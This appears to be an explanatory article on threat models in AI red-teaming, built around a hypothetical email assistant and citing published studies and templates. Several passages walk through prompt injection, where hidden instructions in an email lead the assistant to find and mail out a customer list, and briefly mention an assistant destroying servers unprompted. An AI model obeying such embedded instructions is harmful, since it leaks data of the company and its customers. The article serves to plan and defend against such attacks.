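# Threat models and testing tools in AI red-teaming

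## What AI red-teaming is and what a threat model does for it

AI red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that the system's owner learns of weaknesses before someone else exploits them. The people who search, often with the help of programs, are the red team. They might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or trick a company's email assistant into sending the customer list to a stranger. Because nobody can try everything, a well-planned exercise starts from a threat model, which is a written statement of what the system is, who might cause harm through it, how, under what conditions, and what counts as harm.

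### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" dates from the United States in the 1960s. In war games during the Cold War, Blue represented the Western side and Red represented its opponents, after the flags of the communist states. The Red players had to think like the enemy. Sigma II-64, a classified Pentagon game about the war in Vietnam, at times divided its Red side into separate teams for North Vietnam, the Viet Cong, China and the Soviet Union. Later exercises targeted real installations. Red Cell, a US Navy unit formed in 1984, staged attacks on naval bases, ships and submarines. In June 1997, the National Security Agency acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks.

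Computer security kept the name and the method. A cyber red team breaks into an organization's networks at its request, then reports how it got in. According to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, this work counts as red-teaming only if the team imitates a real adversary.

Red-teaming spread to AI gradually. Microsoft's AI red team began with ordinary security flaws and with evasion attacks on older machine-learning models, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier misreads it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team's own account, attributes the team's later growth partly to models that could handle images and sound, and partly to agentic systems, which can use outside tools and take actions. These abilities give an attacker more ways in and make a successful attack more harmful. ChatGPT's release in November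 2022 brought AI red-teaming to wide public attention. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked several companies' language models in an open contest.

The older cyber red-teaming community and the newer AI one still barely overlap. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the planning before the attack. A team can use this stage to work out which assets matter and how likely an attack on them is, which is a large part of what a threat model is for.

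### One word for several activities

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws it listed included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the risks of misuse. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop rigorous standards for red-team testing before public release. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines the term about as broadly, to include testing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to the infrastructure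 around a model.

Definitions that wide cover quite different kinds of work, one of which is expert probing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022 to probe GPT-4 and eventually recruited 41, in fields from chemistry to law. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts on the single question of whether its model could help someone cause harm by biological means. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists several distinct uses for outside testers, including discovering new risks and stress-testing existing defenses.

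For automated testing, Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another. A scoring program picked out the questions likely to draw a harmful reply, the model under test answered them, and the scoring program marked the answers. Versions of this method produced about 500,000 opening questions, which drew offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written for earlier work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats an attack model, a target model and a judge model as the typical parts of an automated exercise.

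Organizers of public red-teaming contests want many kinds of people rather than one kind of expertise. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) summarizes most exercises in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behavior, and analyze the results. It also raises the question of who decides which behavior is bad. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a broader definition, in which red teams also question the assumptions behind a system's design, and the governance around it, from the time the system is first conceived.

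Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told IEEE Spectrum that the concept is not always well defined. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 cases, 38 manual and 190 automated, and compared the instructions given to the human or machine testers. Some testers received little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others received a named risk area with its own list of subcategories. The researchers conclude that the instructions for two exercises may have almost no properties in common, even when both exercises nominally test the same system for the same class of harm.

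A reader therefore learns very little from being told only that a company "red-teamed" its model. The 150 hours with biosecurity experts and the half a million questions aimed at offensive language tested for different harms, so the results of one are not evidence about the other. An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), sorted exercises by threat model and by other features, such as their definition of red-teaming and the model's version and stage of development.

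### Where threat models come from

Software engineers were writing threat models long before chatbots. One of the best-known methods is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999. The name stands for six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An engineer draws a diagram of the system and asks which of the six could happen to each part. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a later statement by security practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what is the team working on, what could go wrong, what will the team do about it, and was the work good enough? Red-teaming mostly serves to find out what could go wrong and whether the defenses are good enough.

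An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that this tradition is harder to apply to generative AI. STRIDE assumes deterministic software, where the same input produces the same result. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, so a tester can offer only statistical assurance, and one failed attack is weak evidence that the next will fail.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models, state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before claiming that a defense works. For example, someone attacking a spam filter might want to get one advertisement delivered, or to make the filter so unreliable that people turn it off. The attacker may have a full copy of the filter, or may see only which messages get through. They may be able only to reword messages, or also to slip false examples into the filter's training data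 (data poisoning). A filter that withstands rewording may fail against poisoning, so a claim that the filter is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. The same three categories apply to attacks such as membership inference, where the goal is to learn whether a particular record was in the training data.

AI red-teaming takes the system diagram from one tradition and the description of the attacker from the other, but neither is quite enough. In an example from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a general-purpose chatbot gives false legal advice to an ordinary user, who acts on it and is fined. Nobody attacked the system, and no security property in the STRIDE sense failed. Red-teamers can find this fault only if someone has written down beforehand that wrong legal advice counts as harm and that well-meaning users are among the people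 to imitate.

### Testing a model and testing a system

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI email assistant. The assistant is built on a language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. The company has added standing instructions about how to behave, data (the mailbox and the company's files), and tools (here, the ability to send mail). There are also safeguards, meaning anything intended to prevent harm, including the refusals the developer trained into the model, a filter on outgoing messages, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. The target system is the model together with whichever of these the testers are working with.

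Testers can find different problems depending on how much of the system they have. A tester with only the bare model can ask it for something harmful and see whether it refuses, but can't discover that the company's assistant leaks files, because the bare model has no files and no way to send them. Testing the bare model can also overstate the risk, since it may produce text that the company's outgoing filter would have stopped. Sinha and colleagues point out that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if the controls around them are right. They add that real attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it is the AI.

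Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, supports this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 specialists first explored the model without Microsoft's own safeguards and listed the risks they found. More than 50 then tested the chat product with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds, and found new risks even though they had the earlier list. The case comes from Microsoft itself and doesn't include a count of the new risks, so it shows that this model-only test missed some risks but not how much such tests miss in general.

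A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to comply with a request that it should refuse. In *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as though its owner had given them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The terms are used loosely. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, calls it prompt injection when a user coaxes a chatbot with a "grandma" persona, which is a jailbreak by these definitions. The *judge* is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as reached, under a stated counting rule. If a red team pursues 50 goals against the email assistant and the judge finds that it reached 6, the rate is 12%.

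### What a locked vault is evidence of

CSET's central claim is that the threat model determines the rest of the exercise, including which tests are allowed and what counts as a harmful output. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, but if it is worried about a con artist who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. The choice also rules out some tests, because a visitor carrying lockpicks would look suspicious to the employees he hopes to persuade.

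If the team gets in, the bank has a proven weakness. If the vault stays locked, CSET writes, that is evidence that the security measures work. But it is evidence only about the break-ins the team tried, and CSET's warning about a false sense of security partly makes this point. In an invented example, the bank puts a 30% chance on the lock being easy to pick and, separately, a 30% chance on an employee being easy to fool. The team tries to pick the lock, which would work nine times out of ten on a weak lock, and fails. The chance that the lock is weak falls to about 4% (0.03 divided by 0.73), but the chance that an employee is easy to fool remains 30% because the team never tried to fool one.

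It is harder to tell whether an AI system has failed than whether a vault is open, because the answer often depends on how failure is defined, and the threat model has to supply that definition. In its biosecurity work, Anthropic held that a single alarming answer was not enough to cause real-world harm, and that a model would need to give precise and reliable information across many tasks. Under a threat model for a children's homework helper, the same answer would clearly be a failure.

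Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers to test how much the written brief affects the outcome. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacking model and its method stayed the same throughout. Each version yielded 100 attacks on each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very broad and very exact descriptions of the harm both led to higher success rates than descriptions in between. Including examples in the instructions was also associated with higher success rates, while explicit definitions of harm were associated with lower ones.

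That last result doesn't necessarily count against defining harm carefully in a threat model. A lower success rate can mean that the attackers were aiming at something narrower and harder to reach, and a red team that wants to learn about one particular danger should accept a lower success rate. The headline figures measure how often attacks worked, not which harms they revealed, so they support CSET's claim about scope only indirectly. But they do show that changing the wording alone can change the results.

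CSET extends the claim from the written brief to the software. After examining 23 testing resources, it concluded that whoever builds a testing tool has some attack, kind of system and kind of user in mind. Those assumptions amount to a threat model inside the tool, whether or not the red team shares it. CSET's example also applies to the email assistant. One tool might use prompt injection to trick the assistant into mailing out confidential data. But the assistant might also destroy some of the company's digital infrastructure on its own while working for an employee who meant no harm. This second threat involves different people, harm and consequences. The company could run the prompt-injection tool repeatedly without finding a leak and still learn nothing about whether the assistant will delete its servers.

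## Writing the threat model before testing

The company with the email assistant should therefore write its threat model before it chooses a tool or recruits testers. The writers can do this in seven steps:

1. Describe the system and its privileges, meaning what it can read and what it can do.
2. List the people involved, including anyone whose words can reach the system.
3. Name the vulnerability, which is the flaw that would let something go wrong.
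4. Trace the harm from the system's behavior to whoever ends up worse off.
5. Note which defense should prevent it.
6. Rank the threats, since there will be more of them than the team can test.
7. Write down what will count as a failure.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a Microsoft paper (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), recommends starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts from a favorite attack will find where that attack works, whether or not it would harm anyone. But the writers of a threat model also need a description of the system early on, because what the system can do limits the harm it can cause. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't email the customer list to an outsider. In practice, the writers will go back and forth between the harms and the system description.

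### Three published templates

CSET's template is a table with six columns: AI system, AI privileges, human actors, vulnerability, downstream impacts and potential defense. Bullwinkel and colleagues use five parts: system, actor, TTPs, weakness and impact. TTPs are tactics, techniques and procedures, the security field's term for an attacker's methods. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI ask one question about each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

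| What the writers need to state | CSET | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | AI system | System | Partly, under "posed by what" |
| What it can do | AI privileges | Within system | No |
| Who causes the harm | Human actors | Actor | "Posed by whom" |
| Their methods | Within vulnerability | TTPs | No |
| The flaw | Vulnerability | Weakness | No |
| The harm | Downstream impacts | Impact | "Risks of what" |
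| Who suffers it | Within downstream impacts | Within impact | "To whom" |
| The expected defense | Potential defense | Not one of the five parts | No |
| What counts as a failure | No | No | No |

CSET's separate column for privileges is useful because privileges change more often than the entries in the other columns. If the company later lets its assistant delete files, the writers can see at once which entry is out of date and which new harms they need to trace.

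Bullwinkel and colleagues separate the attacker's method from the weakness it exploits, while CSET's table combines the two. Suppose the email assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads. An attacker could exploit that weakness through an email, a calendar invitation or an attached document. A company that records only "hidden instructions in emails" may block those emails without fixing the weakness.

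OpenAI's question is much shorter, but it is the only one of the three with a separate part for who is harmed. A stolen customer list harms the customers as well as the company, and a company filling in CSET's table could easily forget them. The words "or what" also cover harm that nobody intended. The question suits a developer whose general-purpose model has dozens of possible uses. Ahmad and colleagues list areas of testing from the natural sciences to persuasion, and their question about privacy is simply whether the model can produce private information or help someone uncover it. For a particular product, the answer would have too little detail. "Leaked customer data, to the company and its customers, posed by an outside attacker" is a complete answer, but a tester wouldn't know from it where to begin.

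None of the templates has a place for the last step. CSET says the threat model should settle how to judge the system's behavior. But in its entry for the email assistant, it writes that the company's data "may be made public or used against them", which a tester can't check at the end of an afternoon of testing.

### The email assistant from start to finish

CSET's table has a row for an assistant of this kind, which can read, write and send email and has access to private company data. The threat model's writers should go further and list each tool. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants that remember earlier conversations, uses a simulated email assistant with two tools for reading the inbox and three for sending, replying and forwarding. It treats the reading tools as the way in for an attacker's text and the sending tools as the way out for stolen data. A list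 like that shows which combinations are dangerous. If the company's assistant could only write drafts, for example, no data could leave until an employee pressed "send". The writers also have to note whether the assistant has a memory, because an instruction planted there could take effect in a later conversation. Suppose this company's assistant has none.

The people involved are the employee who uses the assistant, the colleagues and customers who write to that employee, and an outside attacker. CSET describes the attackers as having "some knowledge of the AI system", which is vague. *Trojan Hippo Bench* is more exact. Its attacker controls the sender field, subject and body of his own messages and may use a misleading display name, but he can't send mail as the user, alter other people's messages in transit, or break into the user's account. The attacker in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*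 (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, can also act only through email, but he knows the published attack techniques and can improve his messages by watching how the system responds.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a compact notation to describe attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker who hides instructions in outside material has an external position and "black-box" knowledge, meaning he sees what the system does but not its inner workings. His goal is to compromise the system's integrity (to make it do something it shouldn't), and the attack may happen once or persist. The notation is useful for comparing threats, but the email company would have to add to it because the company worries mainly about the confidentiality of its data.

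The vulnerability is that the assistant follows hidden instructions to collect company data and send it to the attacker. Writers who are unsure what else could go wrong can start from a published list. The Microsoft AI Red Team published one for agentic systems in April 2025, which includes failures such as impersonation and memory poisoning. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), that first version was largely forward-looking and was based on interviews, threat modeling with other companies and the team's early experience. Microsoft revised it after a year of red-teaming, so a company that copied the 2025 list into its threat model should check it against the revised version.

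Next, the writers trace how the harm would happen. An attacker's email arrives, and an employee asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. The assistant reads the attacker's email, follows its instructions, finds the customer list in the company's files, and sends it out. The attacker sells the list or uses it to send the customers convincing fake invoices. CSET also names the company's finances and plans as data that could leak this way.

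CSET suggests having the assistant ignore malicious instructions in emails and flag attackers to human staff as defenses. This company also filters outgoing mail. If the team writes down where each defense acts, it can later work out which one stopped an attack. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, counted an attack as successful only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defenses missed it, and the assistant made the tool call the attacker wanted. An attack that fails because the assistant never retrieved the email is no evidence that the defenses work.

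### From an outside attacker to a careless employee

A second threat model could have the same assistant, tools and data, but with an employee in a hurry as the person who causes the harm. The employee asks the assistant to send the latest figures to Anna. The assistant picks an Anna who works for a supplier instead of the Anna in accounts, or it attaches the whole customer file when one page would have been enough. The same data leaves through the same tool without an attack.

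To test whether an AI assistant will mistakenly send confidential information to the wrong person, testers need ordinary requests with the kinds of ambiguity found in real offices, such as two contacts with the same first name, a long thread whose recipients changed halfway through, or a spreadsheet with a confidential second page. Emails with hidden instructions are useless for this test. People who know how the sales and accounts staff work are probably the best ones to write the requests, though they may never have heard of prompt injection. A filter for hidden instructions won't help here because there are none to find, but the assistant could ask for confirmation before it sends a file outside the company.

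Harm is harder to define with a careless employee than with an attacker. The company can count any confidential data that reaches an attacker as harm, because nobody at the company wanted him to have it. But the employee asked for the email, and most emails like it are legitimate, so the company needs a rule about who may receive which data. It also has to decide when the assistant shares the blame for an employee's mistake. If the employee types the supplier's address by mistake and the assistant obeys, the company might say the assistant failed only if something in the mailbox or the files pointed to the mistake. Other answers are reasonable, but someone has to choose one before testing starts, or each tester will choose their own.

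The two threats also require different kinds of evidence. An attacker will keep trying until something works, so the company needs to know whether any attack within his reach succeeds. The employee isn't trying to cause a leak, so the company needs to know how often leaks happen in normal use. Suppose 400 employees each make ten requests a day, and the assistant misdirects an email in one of every 10,000 requests. About two emails would be misdirected in a five-day week. A red team that tried 100 typical requests would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one, so the testers have to pick difficult cases or run a very large number of ordinary ones.

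The threat model's column for people has to state each person's intent as well as their position, because an employee can also be an attacker. One scenario in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) involves an internal assistant connected to a company's email. The attacker types into its chat window and tries to make it send every employee a misleading message in the chief executive's name. He uses the same window as a careless employee would, but he has a plan and will rephrase his request if the assistant refuses.

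CSET's legal-advice chatbot is even further from the original case. Its only privilege is to interact with users, who may know nothing about the law or the risks of AI. The suggested defenses are to refuse to give legal advice and point users to reputable sources.

When the email assistant leaks a file, the harm is visible in the outgoing mail. The chatbot's harm happens later, when a user presents a false claim in court and the court imposes a sanction. A tester sees only the chatbot's answer and usually needs a lawyer to say whether it is wrong, and in which jurisdiction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest looking for overconfidence and invented citations in legal uses, and a tester can check citations without legal training. The threat model should also mention what users could lose because of the defense. For example, a chatbot that refuses every legal question avoids giving false legal advice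 but can't tell a tenant where to find the official guidance on evictions.

### Ranking the threats

The company now has at least three threats to its email assistant and probably can't test them all thoroughly. The usual method is to estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and multiply. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Threat | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly cost |
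|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the customer list | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| A careless request causes a serious leak | 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| An insider sends a fake message from the chief executive | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |

On these figures, the team should spend most of its time on the outsider. But if the outsider's chance of success is 1% rather than 5%, the expected cost falls to $20,000 and the careless employee ranks first. Few companies could say confidently which figure is right. The multiplication is still worth doing because it shows which estimate the ranking depends on, and so what the company should try to find out.

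Sinha and colleagues recommend that, before the engagement begins, the team put a value on the system's assets and estimate how likely someone is to exploit them. Real incidents help with that estimate. Microsoft issued an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2025-32711, for an email-based prompt injection attack. The entry is good evidence that such flaws occur in real products, but it doesn't show how many attackers will look for them in a particular company's system. The survey of threats to AI agents reports benchmark success rates above 60% for hidden instructions across the leading models of the time. Those rates measure how often an attempt works under the benchmark's conditions. To estimate the chance of a leak in a given year, the company also needs to know how many people will try.

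A developer of a general-purpose model has less information to base a threat model on, since it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI choose areas to test by considering where they expect the model's abilities to have grown, where earlier models broke content policies, and how people are likely to use the new one. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized areas such as natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behavior. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. OpenAI's staff usually make the first selection, and outside testers then refine or expand it.

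Multiplying probability by severity also works badly for very severe harms that have never happened. Any probability would be close to a guess, and a small change in the guess could move the threat from the top of the list to the bottom. A sensible team might reserve some testing time for such threats wherever they rank.

### Imitating a particular adversary

Even on a ranked list, "an outsider" could be almost anyone. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should imitate specific adversaries, as computer-security teams do. A cyber red team profiles a real group or a type of group, describing its goals, resources and usual methods, and then attacks as that group would. The team bases the profile on threat intelligence (reports of what attackers are doing elsewhere) and on the system's own usage records, and updates it as new information comes in.

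The email company might write two attacker profiles. A fraud gang sends the same message to thousands of companies, copies its attacks from public sources and moves on if no one responds. A spy hired by a competitor wants this one company's product plans, knows the names of its staff and their projects, and can spend months trying. The red team would imitate the gang by sending well-known attacks in bulk, and the spy by writing a few careful messages that fit into an employee's actual work. A filter trained to recognize published attacks might stop nearly everything from the gang and nothing from the spy, so testing only the gang's attacks would overstate how well the filter works.

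The main argument for this approach is that red-teaming is expensive and there are too many possible attacks to test, so a team should look first for the weaknesses that a real attacker is most likely to use. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often test only the model, speculate about threats without real-world evidence, or ignore easier routes to the same end. They cite the criticism that jailbreak researchers rarely check whether a user could have found the same material with a web search. The email company should likewise check whether there are easier ways to get its customer list. If an attacker can get it by writing to an employee and pretending to be the head of sales, then a more resistant assistant protects the list less than the test results suggest.

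Some researchers disagree with the whole framing because they think AI systems and ordinary software are different in kind. They hold that putting AI red-teaming under cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that real attackers target the weakest part of a system. This reply is persuasive for the email assistant, where an attack has to pass through a mail server, a filter and a language model, but much less so for the legal-advice chatbot, where testers have no adversary to imitate. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the "actor" be either an attacker or an ordinary user who means no harm.

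There are two other reasons for caution. Sinha and colleagues argue for a position but report no experiment in which teams that imitated specific adversaries found more serious flaws than teams that didn't. Threat intelligence is likely to be scarce for new kinds of attack. Sinha and colleagues accept that researchers may explore speculative threats, as long as the threat model is comprehensive and grounded in reality.

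A team can instead assume a stronger attacker than it expects to meet. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker in the paper knows the system's complete design, including its prompt templates and the tools it can call. Attacks that fail even with that knowledge should also fail for someone who knows less, but a successful attack doesn't show whether the fraud gang could have managed it. A company deciding whether to launch the assistant may therefore prefer the pessimistic assumption, while a realistic profile is more helpful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

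### Writing down what counts as a failure

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a threat model for jailbreaking as a triple, (s, D, C). The success criterion s takes the attacker's request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is one of the undesirable behaviors and 0 if it isn't. D is a probability distribution over attack goals, which sets how much weight each goal gets. The conditions C cover the attacker's resources and information and any constraints on what he may do.

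To apply this to the email assistant, the writers have to stretch the definition a little. The response must include every action that the assistant takes as well as the text it produces, and the attack goal is a piece of data to steal. For the careless employee, D has to cover ordinary requests instead of attack goals. With invented details, the two threat models could read as follows:

| | Outside attacker | Careless employee |
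|---|---|---|
| s | 1 if at least one real record named in the goal reaches an address that the attacker controls, in any wording or language; otherwise 0 | 1 if the assistant sends data to someone who may not have it under company rules, and the mailbox or files contained a sign of the mistake; otherwise 0 |
| D | Customer list 50%, financial results 30%, product plans 20% | Ordinary requests, in the proportions in which staff make them |
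| C | Up to 20 emails per goal; no access to any employee's account; knows the assistant's general design and the published attacks, but not what the employee will ask; all safeguards on | One request with no second try; a normal working mailbox; all safeguards on |

Each entry settles a question that people could otherwise argue about later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, an attack succeeds only if all the personal information in the user's message reaches the attacker, allowing for slight rewording, so leaking nine details out of ten would not count. The email company would be in serious trouble over a single leaked customer record, so it counts one leaked record as a success. Its criterion also requires the data to arrive. If the assistant tries to send the list and the outgoing filter stops it, s is 0, but the team should still record the attempt because the assistant obeyed the attacker.

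The criterion is separate from the judge that applies it. Chouldechova and colleagues call s an "oracle" because it stands for the correct verdict, which testers usually can't observe directly. Suppose the company puts invented customers into its test files and uses a program as the judge, which searches outgoing mail for their names. If the assistant translates the list into a language with another alphabet before sending it, the program may find nothing and report 0, although s is 1. The team can recognize this error only because it wrote down s beforehand.

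A precise success criterion can still be worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which is clear but has nothing to do with safety. They also found that published studies seldom state their success criteria. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, automated tools can't help a team decide which failures to test for, and people often disagree about what counts as a harm. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges worked all weekend to assess every submission by hand.

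Changing the weights in D can change the overall result even when the assistant's behavior stays the same. Suppose that attacks on the customer list succeed 2% of the time, attacks on the financial results 10%, and attacks on the product plans 30%. With the weights in the table, the overall success rate is 10% (0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%). With equal weights, it is 14%. Both figures are correct, and the company can only choose between them by deciding which data it cares about most.

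For C, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates "some knowledge of the AI system" into knowledge of the model, which can extend to a full copy of its weights (its internal values), and knowledge of the particular situation. A "single-task" attacker knows exactly what the user will ask for, along with details such as file names and recipients' addresses. A "task-universal" attacker knows only the general kind of work, such as that of an email assistant, and needs an attack that will succeed whatever the user asks. The spy might know almost as much as a single-task attacker, but the fraud gang never would, so results from tests that use exact file names apply only to the spy.

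### Signs of a bad threat model

Many companies would begin with an instruction like "check that the email assistant is secure against prompt injection". This can be mistaken for a threat model because it names a type of attack, but it leaves out almost everything the testers need.

If the threat model doesn't name an actor, one tester might imagine a fraud gang and paste in attacks from the internet, while another imagines a malicious employee and spends the week typing into the chat window. Their results would disagree, and nobody could tell which of them had tested the right thing.

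The instruction also lacks a success criterion. Suppose the assistant refuses to share the customer list but tells the attacker that it is in the third-quarter sales folder. The tester reports a leak, because the attacker now knows where the file is. The product manager objects that no customer data left the company. The instruction gives them no way to settle the disagreement, and by then each has a reason to prefer one answer.

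The attacker also has no limit on his attempts, time or money. Suppose that each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 20 emails has an 18% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 500 has a more than 99% chance. A tester who sent one email and a tester who sent 500 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant. Some critics object to setting any threat model in advance because it can narrow what testers look for, but a team that explores freely still has to record how many attempts it made.

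## What a threat model leaves out, and who writes it

The company's two threat models cover an outside attacker and a careless employee. Neither covers an employee who stops reading long emails, relies on the assistant's summaries, and misses the deadline for canceling a supplier's contract because the summary left it out. Nobody attacked the system and no data leaked, so the assistant could pass every test the company planned. The writers could have carefully filled in every column of their template and still missed this failure, because they were thinking about leaks. The main objection to organizing a whole exercise around a threat model written in advance is that it directs testers to the harms its writers already feared.

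### From questioning plans to testing models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (July 2025) bases its version of the objection on the history of red teams. Israeli intelligence created a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to dispute the prevailing view after analysts misjudged Arab troop movements before the 1973 war. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth trained officers to challenge assumptions and consider alternatives. These teams mostly challenged arguments, and the paper contends that AI red-teaming has since narrowed to looking for flaws in individual models, usually after they have been built.

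As a remedy, it proposes red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Testing the model would be only one part of this work. The email company's red team would also ask questions that an attack success rate can't answer. At inception, it would ask whether the assistant needs to send email at all, or whether drafting it would be enough. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice if the summaries got worse. At retirement, it would ask who deletes the customer data left in backups.

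The paper's description of the field is a generalization with exceptions, such as Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, which covered the finished product as well as the bare model. The paper also doesn't compare companies that red-team at all seven stages with companies that don't, and it concedes that its proposal would be hard to coordinate. It recommends wider threat models, which would include social effects and behavior that appears only when several parts of a system interact. The email company could add a row for missed deadlines, but a wider template doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it.

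### Who decides what counts as harm

Other critics focus more on who writes the threat model. Their criticism is called sociotechnical because it treats a technology and the people around it as one system. An early version appears in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which examined six real exercises and 104 research papers. Of those papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that the researchers thought everyone would recognize, such as leaks of private data. When people disagree about what counts as harm, whoever defines it makes a value judgment on behalf of everyone the system affects.

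*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teaming to content moderation, where teams of people deliberate and make value judgments about what to remove. It calls for research into who makes the judgments in red-teaming and how they reach them. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop proposal, suggests that testers' identities and the organizations they work for may affect AI systems in subtle ways. Both papers give good reasons to look for such effects, but they mainly call for research and don't measure the effects themselves.

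*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024) also criticizes many red teams for worrying more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about present harms. This is a separate claim about priorities, and a reader can accept that threat models contain value judgments but still rank the threats quite differently.

### The case for a written plan

Sinha and colleagues reply that no team can test everything, which is also their reason for imitating specific adversaries. They therefore advise red teams to make the threat model as specific as possible and follow it closely. Three of the five people who wrote *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also co-wrote this reply, so the two sides overlap. The earlier paper's complaint that red-teaming is badly structured is also an argument for a written plan.

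The earlier paper also contains evidence against relying on open-ended instructions alone. Organizers often chose such instructions in the hope that testers would explore many kinds of risk, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. The time limit may have caused this rather than the instructions, since crowdsourced testers had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task. None of the six exercises gave crowdsourced testers both open-ended instructions and plenty of time, so it's unclear which was the cause.

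Unfocused testing also produces findings that are hard to rank. Suppose a tester reports that the email assistant wrote a rude reply, invented a meeting, and mentioned one employee's sick leave to another. Without some idea of who would be harmed and how often, the company can't say which problem to fix first, and it may choose the most embarrassing. Leaving harm undefined at the start only postpones the work of defining it. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar problem at OpenAI, where staff have to work out after a campaign whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write one.

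A threat model can also change during an exercise, as attacker profiles do, though this is hard to reconcile with the advice to follow it closely. One solution is to keep the model fixed during each round of testing, so that the results are comparable, and revise it between rounds. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD lists threat modeling among the company's methods and describes responding to unforeseen risks, including after release, as equally important. But a team can only revise its threat model to address risks it has noticed, so some testers need permission to look for risks outside the model.

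### Open-ended and structured testing

OpenAI uses both open-ended and structured testing. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers looking for new risks often receive open-ended instructions and may explore the model as they choose. In structured testing, OpenAI may specify the areas to test, the threat models, and the format for reporting findings.

Open-ended testing and automated testing can inform each other. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in its defenses against misleading images, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts modeled on the testers' prompts, and built automated tests from them for some of these areas. The automated tests could be repeated at much lower cost than the open-ended testing.

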